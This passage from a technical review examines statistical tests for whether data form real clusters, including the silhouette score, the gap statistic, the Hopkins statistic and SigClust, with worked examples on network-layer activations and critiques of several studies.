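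Chance level is 0.5. Gupta and Kumar multiply Ŝ by two other calibrated numbers. One measures how well the groups match the images' class labels, compared with shuffled group labels. The other measures how clearly a single text description fits each group.

The weakness here is the rotation, which moves all the points together and leaves every distance between them unchanged. The silhouette depends only on distances, and k-means would find the same groups in the rotated data, apart from differences due to its random starts. S and μ should therefore be almost equal, and Ŝ close to 0.5, whether the patches form two tight clusters or one smooth cloud. Searching over k is not a problem, provided that the rotated points go through the same search.

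Gupta and Kumar state that rotations preserve distances, but later write that their null destroys the geometric structure. They also report that Ŝ alone perfectly separates real units from the null in the network's last stage, with an AUROC of 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. A null that preserves distances cannot produce this result. Either the program used a different null, or it clustered the real and rotated points differently.

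Even with a better null, the index would test only part of what its name suggests. The 50 points are CLIP embeddings of the image patches that excite one unit most, so gaps between them would not show that the layer's own activations have gaps. Clusters can also match the class labels without any gaps, since a cut through a smooth range from huskies to wolves would match them far better than chance. The ranking of units also depends heavily on the number of patches. Using 40 instead of 50 produced a ranking whose rank correlation with the original was only 0.42.

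The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on ten high-scoring units. Gupta and Kumar took the patch that activated each unit most and replaced it with another patch. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, while a patch from the unit's other group lowered it. The groups seem to differ in their effect on the unit, but the two halves of a continuum could differ in the same way.

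### Comparing partitions of the same data

The silhouette is much better at ranking partitions than at showing that clusters exist. When the points and the distance measure stay the same, the effect of dimension applies to every partition. Rousseeuw stresses that the score depends on the partition, not the algorithm that produced it, so researchers can use it to compare k-means with other methods.

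The silhouette score also helps with choosing k when compact clusters exist. Merging two clusters increases the distances within a group, and splitting one puts each half close to the other, so both errors lower the score. Rousseeuw tested this on 75 points in the plane that visibly form four groups, and k = 4 gave the highest score of all values from 2 to 75.

The silhouettes of individual points can also show which points lie between clusters. In another of Rousseeuw's examples, political science students rated how different twelve countries were from one another. A division into two groups put India with China, Cuba, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, but India's silhouette was −0.04, which marked it as an intermediate case.

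Even when used only to rank clusterings, the silhouette score is unreliable if clusters are weakly separated, very unequal in size, or long. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) tested the score on simulated networks whose nodes form known groups. Using it to choose the number of groups gave the right number consistently when the groups were well separated and almost never when they were weakly separated. When one group was much larger than the others, the number was often too low. Rousseeuw designed the score for compact, clearly separated clusters, and like k-means, it handles long ones poorly. For the two long parallel clusters described earlier, the true partition scores less than 0.2, while a partition that cuts across both clusters scores more than 0.4.

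*Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width* (Batool and Hennig, 2019) proposes algorithms that search directly for the partition with the highest average silhouette score. On unclustered data, the best partition for a given k scores at least as high as the k-means partition, so fixed thresholds would be even easier to pass.

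## The gap statistic and comparison with uniform noise

A silhouette score is hard to interpret because its value on unclustered data depends on the data's shape and dimension. *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set* (Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie, 2001) introduces the gap statistic, which uses unclustered data as a baseline. It compares W, the within-cluster sum of squares, with the W that the same clustering method reaches on artificial data without clusters. The gap statistic is one of the few criteria that can return k = 1.

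The gap statistic has a reputation for finding too many clusters. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, trace this reputation to a 2002 paper by Dudoit and Fridlyand. Whether it is deserved depends on the shape of the data, the artificial data used for comparison and the rule for choosing k.

### Computing the gap

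The procedure has six steps:

1. Run k-means on the real data for k = 1, 2, … up to some maximum, and record log Wₖ each time.
2. Draw n points from a uniform distribution over a box around the data, where n is the number of real points. Repeat this to get B reference datasets.
3. Run k-means on every reference dataset for the same values of k. Write W*ₖᵦ for the result on dataset b.
4. Compute Gap(k) = (1/B) Σᵦ log W*ₖᵦ − log Wₖ.
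5. Compute the standard error sₖ = sdₖ √(1 + 1/B), where sdₖ is the standard deviation of the B values of log W*ₖᵦ.
6. Choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − sₖ₊₁.

The last step starts at one group and stops as soon as adding another group doesn't raise the gap by more than the standard error. It can stop at k = 1 because W₁ is the total sum of squares, which can be computed for any dataset.

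Because of the logarithm, only proportional changes in W matter. If splitting the data into two groups leaves 30% of the variance in the real data and 60% in the reference data, the gap rises by ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. Enlarging the box without changing its shape would raise the gap by the same amount at every k, so the chosen k would stay the same, but the shape of the box matters a great deal.

Tibshirani and colleagues propose two boxes from which to draw the uniform noise. For the feature box, one draws each coordinate independently and uniformly between its smallest and largest observed values. The principal-component box is aligned with the directions in which the data vary most. *Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis* (2012) describes the steps, which are to rotate the data to their principal components, draw uniformly over the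 range of each component, and rotate the artificial points back.

### Why the reference is uniform

Infinitely many distributions have no clusters, and a fair test should use the one that appears most clustered under k-means. If the real data appear more clustered than that one, they would appear more clustered than the others too. Tibshirani and colleagues looked for this distribution among log-concave densities, whose logarithms never curve upward. Such a density has a single peak, and its tails fall off at least as fast as an exponential. Gaussian, uniform and exponential distributions are all log-concave.

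Yip (2004) gives the two theorems in *Estimating the Number of Data Clusters via the Gap Statistic*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Among log-concave densities in one dimension, the uniform distribution has the smallest share of its variance left after the best division into k groups, for every k. With two groups, that share is 25%, so no log-concave density in one dimension can have less than 25% of its variance left.

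In two or more dimensions no log-concave distribution has this property. Rectangles show why. Cutting a uniform rectangle with sides a and 1 across its longer side leaves

(a²/4 + 1)/(a² + 1)

of its variance. That is 62.5% for a square, 32.5% when a = 3 and 25.7% when a = 10. The share keeps falling towards 25% as the rectangle gets thinner, but reaches it only when the rectangle has collapsed into a line and is no longer two-dimensional. Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, restate the result for unimodal distributions in general: there is no least favourable reference without degenerate support, meaning one that has collapsed in this way.

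Tibshirani and colleagues used a uniform box in higher dimensions by analogy with the one-dimensional case, although the theorem that justifies a uniform reference covers only one dimension. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the test will avoid false clusters in the activations of a layer with thousands of units.

### Gaussians, diagonals and rings

The table below shows results for some large datasets without clusters. The percentages are the variance left after the best division into two groups, and the last column gives the original rule's result on a sample of about 1,000 points.

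| Data | Reference | Left in data | Left in reference | Change in gap from k = 1 to 2 | Groups chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on a line | Uniform line | 36% | 25% | −0.37 | 1 |
| Long Gaussian at 45° | Feature box | 43% | 62.5% | +0.38 | Usually 2 |
| Long Gaussian at 45° | Principal-component box | 43% | 32.5% | −0.27 | 1 |
| Gaussian at 45°, stretched almost to a line | Feature box | 36% | 62.5% | +0.54 | 3 |
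| Thin ring | Either box | 59% | 62.5% | +0.05 | More than 4 |

The Gaussian on a line fits the theorem. Splitting it in two reduces the within-cluster spread by a smaller proportion than splitting the uniform line in two, so the gap falls and the rule selects k = 1.

The long Gaussian is the cloud from the discussion of stability, with standard deviation 3 along its length and 1 across. It lies at 45° to the axes, so its spread is the same in both coordinates and the feature box is a square. K-means cuts the cloud across its long direction, which removes more than half of its variance. Cutting the square removes less because it has no long direction. The gap therefore rises by 0.38 from k = 1 to k = 2, then stays level at k = 3, so the rule usually chooses two groups. Stretching the cloud further makes the error worse. As the cloud approaches a line, two groups leave only 36% of its variance,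 and the gap still rises at k = 3.

The principal-component box fixes this because it has the same proportions as the cloud. Splitting a uniform rectangle three times as long as it is wide in two removes more variance than splitting the Gaussian does, so the rule correctly returns one group.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in a network layer. Suppose the activations are a single Gaussian in 2,880 dimensions, the units are correlated and have equal variance, and the first principal component holds 20% of the total variance. Splitting the activations into two groups removes 12.7% of their variance, while splitting uniform noise from a feature box (here a cube) removes only 0.026%. The gap therefore rises by 0.14, far more than its standard error in a sample of 25,000. If the noise comes from a principal-component box instead, splitting it removes 15% of its variance, so the gap falls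 slightly and the rule returns k = 1. Units in a layer are nearly always correlated, so a rise in the gap measured against a feature box is almost no evidence for clusters.

Rotating the reference box doesn't help with a ring, because a ring's variance is the same in every direction and both boxes are squares. Dividing the ring into two, three and four arcs leaves 59%, 32% and 19% of the variance, compared with 63%, 40% and 25% for the square. The gap statistic therefore rises at every step, by 0.05, then 0.18, then 0.05. It keeps rising after that because a thin ring is one-dimensional, so its remaining variance falls like 1/k², while a square's falls only like 1/k. As a result, the rule keeps adding groups even though the ring has no breaks that would separate clusters.

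The first of these steps is small, so sample size matters. The standard error s₂ is about 0.07 with 100 points, 0.02 with 1,000 and 0.005 with 25,000. With 100 points, the rule would often stop at k = 1. Collecting more data makes that less likely, because in a large set of activations even a slight mismatch between the shape of the cloud and the shape of the box will change the gap by more than the standard error.

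### Skewed data

The rule can also find false clusters in skewed distributions, even in one dimension. Suppose that along some direction in activation space, nine in ten inputs lie very close to 0 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density has only one peak, at 0. But k-means can put the upper part of the tail in its own group and leave only 12% of the variance, half of what it leaves for uniform data on a line, so the gap rises by 0.74. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a density with a sharp peak and a long flat tail is not log-concave.

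Someone who defines clusters as mixture components might accept two groups here, the inputs where the direction is active and those where it is inactive. K-means would not find those groups either, because it would cut the tail at about 0.34 and put a third of the active inputs with the inactive ones.

The DataScience+ blog post *Your clusters are stable. That doesn't mean they are real* applies the gap statistic to professional tasters' scores for 1,310 coffees on six qualities, including aroma and acidity. The scores rise and fall together, and the first principal component holds 73.9% of their variance. The gap statistic chose three groups. One had the lowest average on all six scores, one had the highest, and one lay in between, as three slices of a single scale of quality would. On a Gaussian with the same covariance as the coffee scores, the same procedure chose one group.

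DataScience+ attributes the difference to the uniform box, which makes the statistic sensitive to any departure from uniformity, including skewness. This explanation fits the calculation above, though the post doesn't isolate skewness as the cause. The statistic did no better on data with real categories, giving five groups for the body measurements of three penguin species.

### Real clusters that the rule misses

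Because the uniform reference is hard to beat, the gap statistic can miss clusters that do exist. In the earlier comparison, splitting the data into two groups removed a slightly smaller share of the variance for two equal Gaussians with means three standard deviations apart than for a uniform line. The gap therefore falls slightly from k = 1 to k = 2, and the original rule returns one group. The mixture has two peaks once the means are more than two standard deviations apart, so at separations between two and three standard deviations, the rule misses clusters that a histogram of a large sample would show.

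Clusters with unequal numbers of points are even harder to detect. Mohajer and colleagues divided 1,530 points between two round Gaussians in the plane, five standard deviations apart, and grouped them by average linkage, which repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their points. They calculated that the gap statistic finds both clusters only if the larger has less than six times as many points as the smaller, and their simulations matched the calculation. The gap statistic misses a very small cluster because separating it reduces W by less than splitting the box of uniform noise in half does.

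In other simulations by Mohajer and colleagues, the data had two clusters, but on average the gap kept rising as k increased, so the rule gave no value of k. They drew 50 points uniformly from a 100-dimensional cube and placed 50 more along one edge of it. In so many dimensions, the points in the cube are about equally far apart, and each extra group beyond two lowers W by roughly the same amount in the data as in the reference. But W is much smaller in the data because half the points lie in the narrow cluster, so the same drop is a larger proportion of W and the gap grows. With two dimensions instead of 100, the rule gave k = 2.

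Mohajer and colleagues propose dropping the logarithm and comparing W itself. Their version stops adding clusters when W falls by equal amounts in both datasets. However, it was worse at finding two overlapping clusters, and they calculate that it misses the smaller of the two Gaussians in the plane once their sizes differ by a factor of two.

### Choosing k from the gap curve

Many researchers skip the original rule and take the k with the largest gap. Pérez-Reche, whose elbow statistic also uses uniform references, compared the two rules on data without clusters. For each setting he drew 100 datasets, grouped the points in each by Ward's method and tried up to ten groups. The table gives the number of datasets in which each rule correctly returned one group.

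| Unclustered data | Reference | Original rule | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2 dimensions | Feature box | 99 | 11 |
| Uniform, 20 dimensions | Feature box | 100 | 45 |
| Round Gaussian, 2 dimensions | Either box | 100 | 100 |
| Round Gaussian, 20 dimensions | Feature box | 100 | 90 |
| Round Gaussian, 20 dimensions | Principal-component box | 100 | 100 |

Choosing the k with the largest gap produced more than one group in 89 of the 100 uniform datasets in the plane and in 55 of those in 20 dimensions. When the data come from the same kind of distribution as the reference, the true gap curve is flat, so the highest point of the estimated curve depends on chance. If all ten values of k were equally likely to have the largest gap, 90 datasets in 100 would give more than one group. Gaussian data produce this error less often because their gap curve slopes downward from k = 1.

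The original rule almost never made this mistake, because it accepts k = 1 unless a second group brings a clear gain. Pérez-Reche calls this a strength but says the rule does less well when clusters overlap. In his datasets with three widely spread components in five dimensions, it returned one group in 14 of 100 cases and two groups in 17. Choosing the k with the largest gap returned one group in 2 cases and two groups in 9.

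His Gaussians were all round, so the simulations could not show how well a feature box works as the reference for a stretched cloud. He also included no rings or skewed data among the unclustered sets. The original rule's near-perfect results therefore apply only to noise whose shape roughly matches the box.

The result also depends on the software. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* lists five rules for picking k from a gap curve. In its example, a made-up curve with the values 2, 3, 5, 4, 7, 8, 5 and 4, the rules pick 3, 5 or 6 groups. R's default is a rule from 2012, which takes the smallest k whose gap is within one standard error of the first local maximum. The default reference is the principal-component box, which is better for activations. R also sums plain distances by default, while Tibshirani and colleagues sum squared ones, so two people who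 both report "the gap statistic" may have computed different quantities. The coffee result comes from these defaults.

### When the gap statistic finds clusters in noise

The gap statistic mostly avoids finding false clusters in uniform or Gaussian noise if the researcher uses a principal-component box and the original rule for choosing the number of clusters. Under those conditions, it is more likely to miss weak clusters than to find false ones. It does find false clusters, even in the simplest noise, if the researcher instead picks the number of clusters with the largest gap. It also finds them if the researcher uses a feature box and the coordinates are correlated.

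Curved and skewed data are a more serious problem, because changing the box or the rule doesn't fix it. A rise in the gap is evidence that k-means compresses the data better than it compresses a box, which can happen when the data form a continuum that is curved or has a long tail. Mohajer and colleagues cite a proposal to draw the reference data from a normal distribution when clusters differ in density. That would suit a stretched cloud better than a feature box does, but neither reference fits a ring.

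### The Hopkins statistic

The Hopkins statistic also uses a uniform null, but it needs no partition and no k. Brian Hopkins and John Skellam introduced it in 1954 to study how plants are spread over an area. It compares the distances from data points to their nearest neighbours with the distances from random locations to the nearest data point:

1. Pick m of the n data points at random, with m much smaller than n. A common choice is 5% of n.
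2. Draw m random locations uniformly from the region that the data occupy.
3. For each random location, measure the distance uᵢ to the nearest data point.
4. For each chosen data point, measure the distance wᵢ to the nearest other data point.
5. Compute H = Σuᵢ/(Σuᵢ + Σwᵢ).

If the data are uniform, a data point is no closer to its nearest neighbour than a random location is to the nearest data point, and H is about 0.5. If the data form tight clumps, most random locations fall in empty space, so the distances uᵢ are much larger than the distances wᵢ and H approaches 1. Evenly spaced points give values below 0.5. Vaaras and Airaksinen (2025), in *Feature Space Topology Control via Hopkins Loss*, cite H above 0.75 as indicating clustering with 90% confidence.

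That confidence applies only to the uniform null. For example, 1,000 points scattered uniformly along the diagonal of a unit square have no clusters, but their H is 0.997. This is because a random location in the square is on average 0.24 from the diagonal, while each point is on average about 0.0007 from its nearest neighbour. Any data that lie near a line or a curved sheet inside a larger box will score high for the same reason, even if they are spread smoothly along it.

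Vaaras and Airaksinen encountered a version of this problem when they trained networks to produce features with a chosen value of H. In one example, an untrained network's two-dimensional features formed a single large blob with H = 0.89. Training towards H = 0.99 again produced one blob, which they note is easier for the network to form than several clusters. A high H can therefore mean that the points sit together in one place, with empty space around them.

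High dimensions can also push H outside its expected ranges. Vaaras and Airaksinen tried five distance measures, including the usual Euclidean distance, on simulated data with between 2 and 512 dimensions. Only the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest difference in any single coordinate, kept H in the expected ranges throughout.

A rough calculation for a round Gaussian in d dimensions shows one way this can happen. Two data points are typically √(2d) standard deviations apart. A random location in a box with sides r standard deviations long is typically √(d(1 + r²/12)) from a data point. With 1,000 points, r is about 6.5, which gives H ≈ 2.13/(2.13 + 1.41), or 0.60. The dimension cancels out, so this value holds for any large d. A single unclustered cloud therefore scores above 0.5, and the score rises slowly with sample size because more extreme values in each coordinate widen the box.

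Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, applied the statistic to questions from popular benchmarks, which they embedded with a small sentence-embedding network. They computed H with Euclidean distance for 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. The values ranged from 0.609, for 100 prompts about copyright, to 0.896, for 268 questions on world history. They compared these values with 0.5 and took all of them as consistent evidence of clustering.

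Only four of the 15 H values exceed 0.75, and the lower ones are not far above what a single round Gaussian would give. That is roughly 0.56 for 100 points, if the random locations come from a box spanning the range of each coordinate. Embedding coordinates are also correlated, which leaves more of the box empty and should raise H even without clusters. The standard errors are all below 0.002, but they measure only how much H varies across repeated random draws on the same prompts.

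The objection mostly doesn't affect Llewellyn and colleagues' purpose, which was to correct benchmark scores for prompts that resemble one another. Near-duplicates inflate the apparent sample size whether they form separate clusters or vary continuously. Grouping similar prompts reduced the error of their predictions by 4–73%. To support their stronger claim that every benchmark they examined has a clustered structure, they would need to compare the embeddings with unclustered data that have the same covariance.

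## Null models and the SigClust test

A high score is evidence of clusters only if data without clusters would rarely score as high. To find out how often it would, a researcher usually has to simulate unclustered data and score it. The simulated data must go through the same procedure as the real data, because the algorithm, the choice of k and the preprocessing all affect the score. If the real partition is the best of 50 runs but each simulated partition comes from a single run, the real data will tend to score better even if it has no clusters.

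The simulated data must also match the real data in every other property that affects the score, such as the number of points, the dimension and the covariance. The uniform reference data used by the gap and Hopkins statistics often fail to do this. If everything except clusters matches and the real score is still far outside the simulated range, clusters are the remaining explanation. Nobody can match every property of a layer's activations, so the strength of the evidence for clusters depends on how closely the simulated data match the real data.

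### Shuffled labels

Label shuffling keeps the points where they are and repeatedly reassigns their group labels at random, recomputing the score each time. It fails to repeat the clustering procedure. Hennig and Lin note that Anil Jain and Richard Dubes described this "random cluster label" null in a 1988 textbook.

When k-means splits 1,000 points from a single one-dimensional Gaussian into two groups, it cuts them near the mean, and the silhouette score is about 0.55. Shuffling the cluster labels makes each group a random half of the data, so points are on average as close to the other group as to their own, and the score falls within about 0.01 of zero. If the labels are shuffled 200 times, the original score is higher than every shuffled score, and the p-value is (0 + 1)/(200 + 1) = 1/201, or about 0.005, even though the data have no clusters. With 9,999 shuffles the p-value would be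 0.0001, so it reflects only the number of shuffles.

The cluster index (the within-cluster sum of squares for two groups divided by the total sum of squares) behaves the same way. It is about 0.36 for the k-means partition of these points and averages 0.999 for shuffled labels. Keefe and Marron (2023) point out in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters* that labels assigned by coin flips give an index near 1 whether or not the data have clusters.

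Shuffling the labels tests the null hypothesis that they are unrelated to the positions of the points. K-means computes its labels from those positions, so we already know the hypothesis is false for k-means labels. Shuffling makes sense for labels from another source, such as the topic of each text. A small p-value is then evidence that topic is related to the position of the activations, which can be true even if they form a continuum without separate clusters.

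The alternative is to draw new data and cluster them again. Here, k-means is run on each of 200 new samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the 1,000 points. These samples also score about 0.55, and the real score is equally likely to fall at any rank among them. The p-value therefore drops below 0.05 about one time in twenty, as it should when there are no clusters.

### Hennig and Lin's parametric bootstrap

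The Gaussian in this example is a matched Gaussian, which has the same mean and covariance as the real data. Hennig and Lin generalise the idea to any null model that a researcher can fit and simulate from, a technique called the parametric bootstrap. They say the model should keep all the structure in the data that does not count as clustering. The more common bootstrap would not work here because it resamples the real data points, which would copy any clusters into the artificial datasets.

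Each value of k gives its own p-value, and picking the smallest would be cherry-picking. Hennig and Lin average the p-values over k. They compute the same average for each artificial dataset, ranking it among the others to get its p-values, and count how many artificial datasets have an average at least as low as the real one. To choose k, they use the calibrated score from the discussion of silhouettes, which is the number of standard deviations the real score lies above the null mean for that k.

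Hennig and Lin first test whether Americans fall into socio-economic classes. They use data on 17,430 people and eight variables, including income, savings, education and occupation. The null model starts from correlated Gaussian variables and transforms each one to match the real data, with a single peak for income and for savings. It also reproduces the 7,434 people with no savings, because Hennig and Lin judge that a classless society could contain such people too. The real data scored better than all 500 artificial datasets on the averaged p-values, so p = 1/501. The raw silhouette score was highest for two groups, but the null data scored about as well there. After calibration, eight groups scored highest at 4.481, practically tied with three groups at 4.476.

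The second example uses the daily methadone doses of 314 patients in Taiwan over 180 days, with prediction strength as the score. The null model is a single random process that changes doses mostly on the days when patients receive new prescriptions. With one clustering method, the p-values looked significant for several values of k between 5 and 10, but the averaged test gave p = 0.475.

In the third example, the result depends on the null model. Hennig and Lin took 80 snail species on 34 Aegean islands, computed how much the species' ranges differed, turned these differences into points in four dimensions and fitted Gaussian mixtures. Compared with data simulated from a matched Gaussian in the four-dimensional space, eight clusters looked highly significant. But a snail species found on one island is likely to live on neighbouring islands too, and some islands host more species than others.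 When Hennig and Lin simulated raw data with these two tendencies and repeated every step of the analysis, p rose to 0.0697 and the best k fell from eight to two. Researchers who reduce activations to a few components before clustering must also choose whether to simulate the reduced points or the original activations.

A large p-value is easier to interpret than a small one in this method. If the null data often score as well as the real data, a model without clusters, however crude, can account for the score. A small p-value shows only that one fitted version of the null model fails to account for it. Another version might fit the data about as well and produce higher scores, so Hennig and Lin recommend repeating the test with slightly different parameters.

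### SigClust

SigClust, short for "statistical significance of clustering", is a ready-made test that uses a matched Gaussian. Yufeng Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2008 for datasets with far more measurements than samples, such as the activity of thousands of genes in a few hundred tumours. Its null hypothesis is that the data come from a single Gaussian, and its statistic is the cluster index, which is lower when the two groups are tighter. The test has five steps:

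1. Run k-means with k = 2 on the real data and compute the cluster index.
2. Estimate the variances λ₁, …, λ_d of the data along their principal components.
3. Draw n points from a Gaussian with mean zero, these variances and no correlations. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
4. Run k-means with k = 2 on every artificial dataset and compute its cluster index.
5. Take as the p-value the share of artificial indices that are lower than the real one.

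Step 3 doesn't need the mean or the correlations because shifting or rotating a dataset leaves its cluster index unchanged. For a layer with 2,880 units, it needs only 2,880 variances instead of the roughly 4.1 million numbers in the full covariance matrix.

If the real index is lower than every artificial one, the p-value in step 5 is zero, no matter how much lower the real index is. Researchers therefore often also report a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the real index and the mean of the artificial ones. They then use a normal distribution to convert the z-score into a p-value.

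In the earlier example of a layer whose first principal component holds 20% of the variance, a single Gaussian has an index of 0.873. Across samples of n points, the index has a standard deviation of about 0.16/√n, or 0.001 for 25,000 activations. An index of 0.860 from the real activations would therefore lie 13 standard deviations below the mean. For small samples in many dimensions, the large-sample formula is very inaccurate, and simulation is essential. With 100 points from a round Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the formula predicts that the best split removes 0.06% of the variance, but even a random split removes 1% on average.

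### Estimating the variances in high dimensions

Step 2 is difficult when there are fewer points than dimensions. The sample covariance matrix of n points then has at most n − 1 variances above zero, and it overestimates the largest ones. For example, if 400 points are drawn from a round Gaussian in 2,880 dimensions, with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the sample's first principal component will have a variance of about 13.6. With 25,000 points, that variance will be about 1.8.

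SigClust assumes that a few directions carry large variances and that all the others contain background noise with the same variance σ². It estimates σ from the median absolute deviation of all the numbers in the data table, which a few extreme values hardly affect. The original version of the test, called hard thresholding, raises every sample variance below σ² to σ² and leaves the others unchanged. This increases the total variance, so the first component's share can be too small. The artificial datasets then have cluster indices that are too high, and the real data look clustered by comparison.

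*Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* proposes to shrink the large variances as well. If λ̃ⱼ is the sample variance along component j, the new estimate is

λ̂ⱼ = max(λ̃ⱼ − τ, σ²),

where τ is the number that makes the estimates add up to the total sample variance. Soft thresholding sometimes shrinks the first variance too much, which again makes the test reject too often. The paper's recommended version therefore simulates each dataset with both sets of variances and keeps the lower of the two cluster indices.

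The table gives the number of false rejections at the 5% level among 100 samples from a single Gaussian. Each sample had 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction except the first.

| Variance in the first direction | True variances | Sample variances | Hard | Soft | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 30 | 7 | 0 | 58 | 6 | 5 |
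| 200 | 6 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The combined version avoids the worst errors of the other two. The unadjusted sample variances never caused a false rejection either, but they made the test worse at detecting real clusters. Even with the true variances, the test rejected 19 round Gaussians instead of the expected 5 or so, so estimating the variances is not the only source of error. The choice between these methods matters much less for tens of thousands of activations than for a few hundred averaged ones.

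The same paper applied the test to known subtypes of breast cancer, using the activity of 4,000 genes. The test clearly separated the basal subtype from the others. For luminal A (154 tumours) and luminal B (81 tumours), the combined version gave p = 1. The paper describes the two as essentially one stretched Gaussian with an important clinical division inside it. A layer could likewise contain a distinction that matters to its users without containing two clusters.

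### Testing a hierarchy of splits

SigClust tests only one split into two groups. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) extends it to methods that merge points step by step into a tree, such as Ward's method. The extended test starts at the top of the tree, where the last merge joined all the points. At each branching, it fits a Gaussian to the points below, draws artificial datasets from it, builds a tree for each one by the same method, and compares their top splits with the real one. It goes on to the two branches below only if the result is significant.

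A tree involves many tests, and some would be significant by chance. To keep the probability of any false split at or below α, Kimes and colleagues require the p-value at a branching with Nⱼ of the N points to be below

α(Nⱼ − 1)/(N − 1).

With α = 0.05, a branching that holds a tenth of the points needs a p-value below about 0.005. Stopping at the first non-significant result also avoids testing one side of an arbitrary cut. Half of a Gaussian is not Gaussian, so such a test could be significant for that reason alone. Testing the groups from a k-means partition one at a time has the same problem.

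In a set of 300 tumours, 100 from each of three cancer types, the top two splits were significant (p = 9 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁵) and separated the types almost perfectly. No further split within a cancer type was significant.

Simulations by Kimes and colleagues also show why the artificial data should go through the same algorithm as the real data. They applied Ward's method to 100 datasets, each drawn from three round Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, with centres spaced 8 standard deviations apart along a line. Standard SigClust, which relies on k-means, supported three clusters in none of the datasets. When they applied Ward's method to the artificial data too, the test supported three clusters in 66 of them.

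### Rejecting one Gaussian is not finding clusters

The main objection to SigClust is that data can depart from a Gaussian in many ways without forming clusters. Pérez-Reche ran the test on 100 datasets spread uniformly over a square, and it rejected the single Gaussian for 73 of them. For round Gaussian data in the plane, it did so for 2. The best split into two clusters leaves 62.5% of a uniform square's variance within the clusters, compared with 68.2% for a matched Gaussian, so with enough points the test would reject the Gaussian for uniform squares nearly every time. In 20 dimensions, the split leaves 96.3% for uniform data and 96.8% for Gaussian data, and SigClust rejected the single Gaussian for 9 uniform datasets and 8 Gaussian ones.

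The test's developers accept this. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* states that SigClust is meant to reject uniform data, because it defines a cluster as a sample from one Gaussian. Keefe and Marron call it, strictly speaking, "a test of Gaussianity". A rejection is therefore evidence of multiple clusters under the Gaussian definition, but it doesn't establish that a layer has separate kinds of input.

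SigClust detects only those departures from a Gaussian that let k-means remove more variance than expected. Examples include a thin ring and the skewed data from the discussion of the gap statistic. Heavy tails usually make k-means remove less variance than expected. In one dimension, the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, has a cluster index of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for a Gaussian. In a layer with heavy-tailed activations, SigClust could therefore miss real clusters, as well as reject the Gaussian null when the data form a curved continuum.

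Helgeson and Bair replace SigClust's Gaussian null with a more flexible one that has a single peak. They smooth the distribution of each variable just enough to leave one peak, draw values from the smoothed distributions, and combine them so that the artificial data have the covariance of the real data. The rest of the test is unchanged.

Their test gave false positives in 7 of 100 datasets, each with 1,000 points from the surface of a five-dimensional sphere. SigClust gave false positives in 41 or 83, depending on how it estimated the variances. Their test also detected two heavy-tailed clusters in 97 of 100 datasets, while SigClust detected them in 68 or 69.

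The method did less well on 500 points with 75 variables, 50 of them uniform. It found clusters in 12 of 50 datasets that had none, while the standard versions of SigClust did so in 15 to 50. Correlated variables are another problem, because the method reproduces the correlations by making each artificial variable a weighted sum of several independent ones, and such sums tend to look more Gaussian than their parts. In a layer where thousands of units are correlated, the null may be close to a matched Gaussian. The null also wouldn't fit a ring, because the method draws the values for each direction independently and so fills in the hole.

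For data with more variables than points, Helgeson and Bair first keep only the variables that differ most between the two groups. They do not repeat this selection on the artificial data, which biases the comparison toward finding clusters. They found no false positives in 30 unclustered datasets of this kind, but the datasets came from only three simple distributions.

### Clusters that SigClust misses

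The cluster index can also fail to detect clear clusters. Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit*, prove that this happens when the data vary much more in some other direction than between the clusters. The two long parallel clusters from the discussion of k-means meet this condition. K-means cuts both clusters across their length, which leaves 42% of the variance within the resulting halves. A matched Gaussian has the same longest direction and the same total variance, so its best cut also leaves 42%. SigClust therefore cannot distinguish the clusters from the Gaussian, even with more data.

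Chakravarti and colleagues propose a different test, called RIFT (relative information fit test). It splits the data at random into two halves. On the first half it fits one Gaussian, p̂₁, and a mixture of two Gaussians, p̂₂. For each of the n points xᵢ in the second half it computes

Rᵢ = log(p̂₂(xᵢ)/p̂₁(xᵢ)),

which is positive where the mixture gives the point a higher density. The mixture wins if the average of the Rᵢ is significantly above zero. Suppose that 12,500 held-out activations have an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√12,500 = 0.0045, so the average lies about 4.5 standard errors above zero. A variant counts how many of the Rᵢ are positive, which makes the test less sensitive to extreme points.

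RIFT tests whether a mixture of two Gaussians fits the data better than one Gaussian, without assuming that either model is true. Chakravarti and colleagues prove that with enough data it will detect any distribution that the mixture fits better. It therefore detects the parallel clusters that SigClust misses, but it shares SigClust's main weakness of finding clusters in non-Gaussian data that has none. For example, two Gaussians side by side fit points spread uniformly along a line better than one does. Fitting unrestricted covariance matrices is also impractical in thousands of dimensions, so a researcher would have to reduce the dimensionality of the activations first.

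SigClust also misses small clusters. In the earlier example of 990 points around 0 and 10 points around 8, k-means splits the large cluster and leaves 53% of the variance within clusters. It would leave only 36% for a matched Gaussian, so the p-value would be close to 1, even though the small cluster is obvious on a plot.

Keefe and Marron met this problem in data on 551 kidney tumours, three of which lay far from the rest. The k-means split was highly significant, with an index 11.8 standard deviations below the null mean, but it did not separate these three. The partition that did had an index close to 1. Their remedy gives small groups more weight:

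WCI = [W₁/n₁ᵍ + W₂/n₂ᵍ] / [T₁/n₁ᵍ + T₂/n₂ᵍ].

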